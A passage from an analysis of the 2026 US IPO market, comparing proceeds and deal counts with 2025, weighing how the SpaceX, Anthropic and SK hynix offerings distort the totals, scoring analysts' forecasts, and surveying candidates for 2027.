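|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 34 | $9.9bn | $9.9bn | 53 IPOs, $8.5bn |
| April to June | 48 | $104.8bn | $29.8bn | 44 IPOs, $7.0bn |
| July to mid-October | 32 | $32.9bn | $6.4bn | 64 IPOs, $15.3bn (to September) |
| Year to mid-October | 114 | $147.6bn | $46.1bn | 161 IPOs, $30.8bn (to September) |

Renaissance Capital has also given 35 for the first quarter, which would move one IPO out of the third row.

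Companies raised more than four times as much in the spring of 2026 as in the spring of 2025, even excluding SpaceX. In the summer and early autumn, excluding SK hynix, they raised less than half as much as in the previous summer, even though the 2026 figure covers two more weeks.

Nasdaq's own numbers show the same drop, though its headline figure understates it. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq IPOs Fall to 46 as Issuers Reconsider Listing Timing* (2026) reports 46 IPOs on the exchange in the third quarter, down 39% from 76 a year earlier. Only 15 were operating companies, down 67% from 46 a year earlier, and the rest were SPACs. Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, described recent conditions as a "modest softening", which fits the long list of companies still preparing to go public better than it fits these figures.

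The typical offering was much larger than in 2025. In the first quarter, 22 of the 34 IPOs raised $100 million or more, so the median was at least $100 million, compared with $15 million for the whole of 2025. The second-quarter median was probably above $100 million too. In the seven weeks from 11 May, 19 of 24 company IPOs, including SpaceX's, raised at least that much, so only six of the quarter's other 24 had to do the same for the median to reach $100 million. After June, the IPOs other than SK hynix averaged about $206 million, but the median was probably lower because the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's alone raised $1 billion of the total.

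The fall in the number of IPOs began with very small companies. In the first quarter of 2025, 15 companies raised at least $100 million and 38 raised less. In the first quarter of 2026, 22 raised at least $100 million and 12 raised less. A forecast that was wrong about the total number of IPOs could therefore still have been right about companies the size of those in the technology pipeline, at least early in the year.

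Technology's share of the money raised in IPOs depends mainly on whether SpaceX counts as a technology company. The advisory firm Stout (2026) counts 11 technology, media and telecoms IPOs in the first half, which raised $9.1 billion. It puts industrials at $87.7 billion, which must include SpaceX. On that basis, technology raised about 7% of the total, but its share would be about 63% if SpaceX were included.

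Without SpaceX, technology's share of the money raised is 15%, most of it from Cerebras. But Stout's total appears to include SPACs, and using PwC's figures to remove them raises technology's share to about 24% of the money and 16% of the IPOs. Renaissance Capital's figure for 2025 was 22% on both measures. These comparisons are rough because they mix counts from different sources, but they suggest that technology kept its share of the money only because of Cerebras.

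In the third quarter, SK hynix alone made technology's share at least 78% of proceeds. In October, by contrast, hardly any technology companies listed.

### SK hynix: new in New York, already listed in Seoul

SK hynix sold American depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares in a foreign company and trade in the US. Its ordinary shares already traded in Seoul, so this was not an IPO in the sense of a company's first sale of shares to the public. But the SEC defines an IPO as the first time a company offers shares to the public "in a registered offering". That means registered in the US, so a company already listed in Korea can qualify.

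Axios' *U.S. IPO market poised to break records* (2026) called SK hynix's $26.5 billion sale a "cross-listing" but, following Renaissance Capital, included it in the year's IPO proceeds. Its 13 July total of $141.2 billion is exactly Renaissance Capital's first-half total plus the SK hynix sale.

The table shows how much that choice matters. The July figures come from Renaissance Capital, and the third-quarter total from the Nasdaq Economic Institute, as reported by EconoTimes.

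| Measure | With SK hynix | Without SK hynix |
|---|---|---|
| July proceeds | $29.3bn, six times the ten-year average | $2.8bn, 40% below the average |
| Third-quarter proceeds | $34bn | $7.5bn |
| Month when 2026 passed the 2021 record of $142.4bn | July | November |
| Proceeds to mid-October, without SpaceX | $72.6bn | $46.1bn |

The total should include SK hynix when measuring how much new stock US investors had to absorb, but not when judging whether private companies managed to go public, because SK hynix was already public.

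### The rest of the market

Adding Anthropic's $81.3 billion to the mid-October total gives $228.9 billion, excluding the few other offerings since then, which were mostly in health care.

$228.9 billion − $75.0 billion (SpaceX) − $81.3 billion (Anthropic) = $72.6 billion

$72.6 billion − $26.5 billion (SK hynix) = $46.1 billion

The 202 IPOs of 2025 raised $44.0 billion. The rest of the 2026 market raised 65% more than that with SK hynix included, but 5% more without it.

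Data from Dealogic, which tracks share offerings, casts doubt on even the 5%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026) gives $201.8 billion from 64 IPOs on Nasdaq and $20.8 billion from 42 on the New York Stock Exchange. The total is $222.6 billion, or $39.8 billion without the three largest. EY's total for 2025, also based on Dealogic data, was $47.4 billion. However, EY counted 216 IPOs and seems to have included underwriters' extra shares, which the 2026 figure apparently leaves out. Companies outside the three largest IPOs therefore probably raised about as much as companies did in 2025, from far fewer offerings.

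### Forecast by forecast

The forecasts below made very different kinds of claim, so several have no entry for a measure.

| Forecast | Money | Number of IPOs | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Capital: 200 to 230 IPOs, $40bn to $60bn | Missed, far too low | Missed, too high | Missed, though defence did well |
| Matt Kennedy: biggest year since 2021 | Met | Missed | No forecast |
| Goldman Sachs: 120 IPOs, $160bn | Missed, too low | Missed, too high | No forecast |
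| Bloomberg: could match the 2021 record of $195.2bn | Met | No forecast | No forecast |
| PitchBook: 47 or 68 venture-backed IPOs | No forecast | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| EY: a potential wave of AI listings | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Kim Posnett of Goldman Sachs: an IPO mega-cycle | Undecidable | Undecidable | No forecast |

Excluding the three largest offerings, proceeds were $46.1 billion, which is within Renaissance Capital's forecast range. Adding SK hynix back puts the total above the range. But the firm had named SpaceX and Anthropic as candidates, so it can't count the match with the narrower total as a successful forecast.

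Its forecast for the number of IPOs was clearly too high. Reaching 200 would have taken 86 more in the eleven weeks after mid-October, or almost eight a week, compared with an average of fewer than three a week until then. Institutional Investor counted only nine in all of October. Kennedy's looser prediction required an even higher total for the year, at least 203.

The firm's revised forecast, in its September fall preview, was not much more accurate. It expected 40 to 70 sizable IPOs to raise more than $125 billion by year-end, bringing the total to about 200 IPOs and $275 billion. Even with Anthropic's offering, the amount raised was about $46 billion below that forecast. OpenAI's delay could explain the shortfall, since the firm had described its listing as only possible, but one company's delay cannot explain why there were so many fewer IPOs than forecast.

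Goldman's forecast is harder to check because these figures don't include its own count for 2026. Goldman counted just over 60 of the 202 IPOs in 2025, so under the same rules its count for 2026 would surely have been much lower than the 114 recorded by mid-October. The $228.9 billion raised is above even the top of Goldman's range, which was almost $200 billion. Without SK hynix, the total would be about $202 billion, which is close to the top of the range and well above the central forecast.

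Goldman underestimated the giants but overestimated the rest of the market, which fell short of $80 billion with or without SK hynix. The $80 billion was apparently Goldman's figure for a year without most of the giants.

Renaissance Capital's total for 2026 proceeds passed Bloomberg's figure for the 2021 record, but by only about $7 billion if SK hynix is excluded. That margin would be too small to rely on when the totals come from different sources, except that Bloomberg reported higher totals than Renaissance Capital for both 2021 and 2025.

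Renaissance Capital's December outlook was more specific than the other forecasts about which sectors would take part. The firm expected growth in venture-backed companies, saw opportunities in financial technology, digital assets and defence, and thought consumer companies looked ready for a comeback. Aerospace and defence did feature prominently. Among consumer companies, Jersey Mike's went public, but demand for its shares was muted. In digital assets, BitGo's shares fell and Kraken stayed private. The firm found in its second-quarter review that venture-backed technology companies were still largely absent. Industrial companies raised the most in more than a decade even without SpaceX, mainly because AI data centres need equipment and power. AI suppliers and biotech led the year, which gave it some variety, but not of a kind that would have helped software companies.

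Comparing the market without SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic with 2025 is fairer, but the result is also mixed. Proceeds passed the $44.0 billion mark. Without SpaceX, 40 companies had raised $100 million or more in the first quarter and the seven weeks from 11 May alone, so the 72 needed for an improvement was within reach. Nothing suggests that the number of venture-backed technology companies going public was well above the nine in 2025.

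Other countries had a similar year. *报告显示：全球募资额同比大幅增长 头部项目集中度显著提升* (孙, 2026) reports EY's late-November estimate that global proceeds had risen 143% in 2026 while the number of listings had fallen 13%. EY attributed the rise to the same three offerings. PwC put global proceeds at a five-year high of $227.3 billion at the start of October, before Anthropic listed, according to *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (Investment Week, 2026).

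### Expectations for 2027

Nasdaq was hopeful going into the winter. Its CEO, Friedman, said in October that companies in some sectors were "re-evaluating the timing of their IPOs", but she called the long-term pipeline robust (Biswas, 2026, *Nasdaq CEO flags ‘modest softening’ in IPO market as macro uncertainty hits debuts*). The Nasdaq Economic Institute expected US activity to stay solid into early 2027, even though its monthly indicator had just fallen to a six-month low. Nasdaq earns listing fees, so it has an incentive to be optimistic.

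On the eve of Anthropic's debut in November, Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital told Marketplace that it could bring a "next wave of AI" companies to market. Until then, most AI companies that went public had been suppliers of chips, data centres and equipment. Anthropic's first-day gain is encouraging for other AI model developers, but few of them have comparable revenue.

中财网's *散户力量推动IPO市场 工业AI链成2026主线* (2026) reports that in early December Kristen Grippi of the investment bank Evercore expected data-centre services and power generation to keep producing IPOs, with no sudden collapse if data-centre construction slowed. Grippi expected health care to get more attention in 2027, alongside industrials, and predicted that individual investors would receive 5% to 10% of the shares in future IPOs. That would be up from the low single digits in the past but well below the 20% at SpaceX and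 about 15% at Anthropic.

Grippi said the cloud-computing companies that had not yet listed were merely delayed, but that they would look for other funding if markets stayed volatile. The second point weakens the first, because a company that finds other funding, like Motive or Databricks, may not list for years.

The list of candidates for 2027 is already long. In September, Renaissance Capital identified 18 companies that had made significant progress towards listing in 2027, and its examples of likely technology IPOs included the defence company Anduril, Canva and the data-centre operator CyrusOne. Patel adds several more, most of them delayed from 2026, including OpenAI, Databricks, Kraken, the payments-data company Plaid and the British digital bank Monzo. A long list is weak evidence that 2027 will be busy, because each delayed IPO is added to the next year's candidates.
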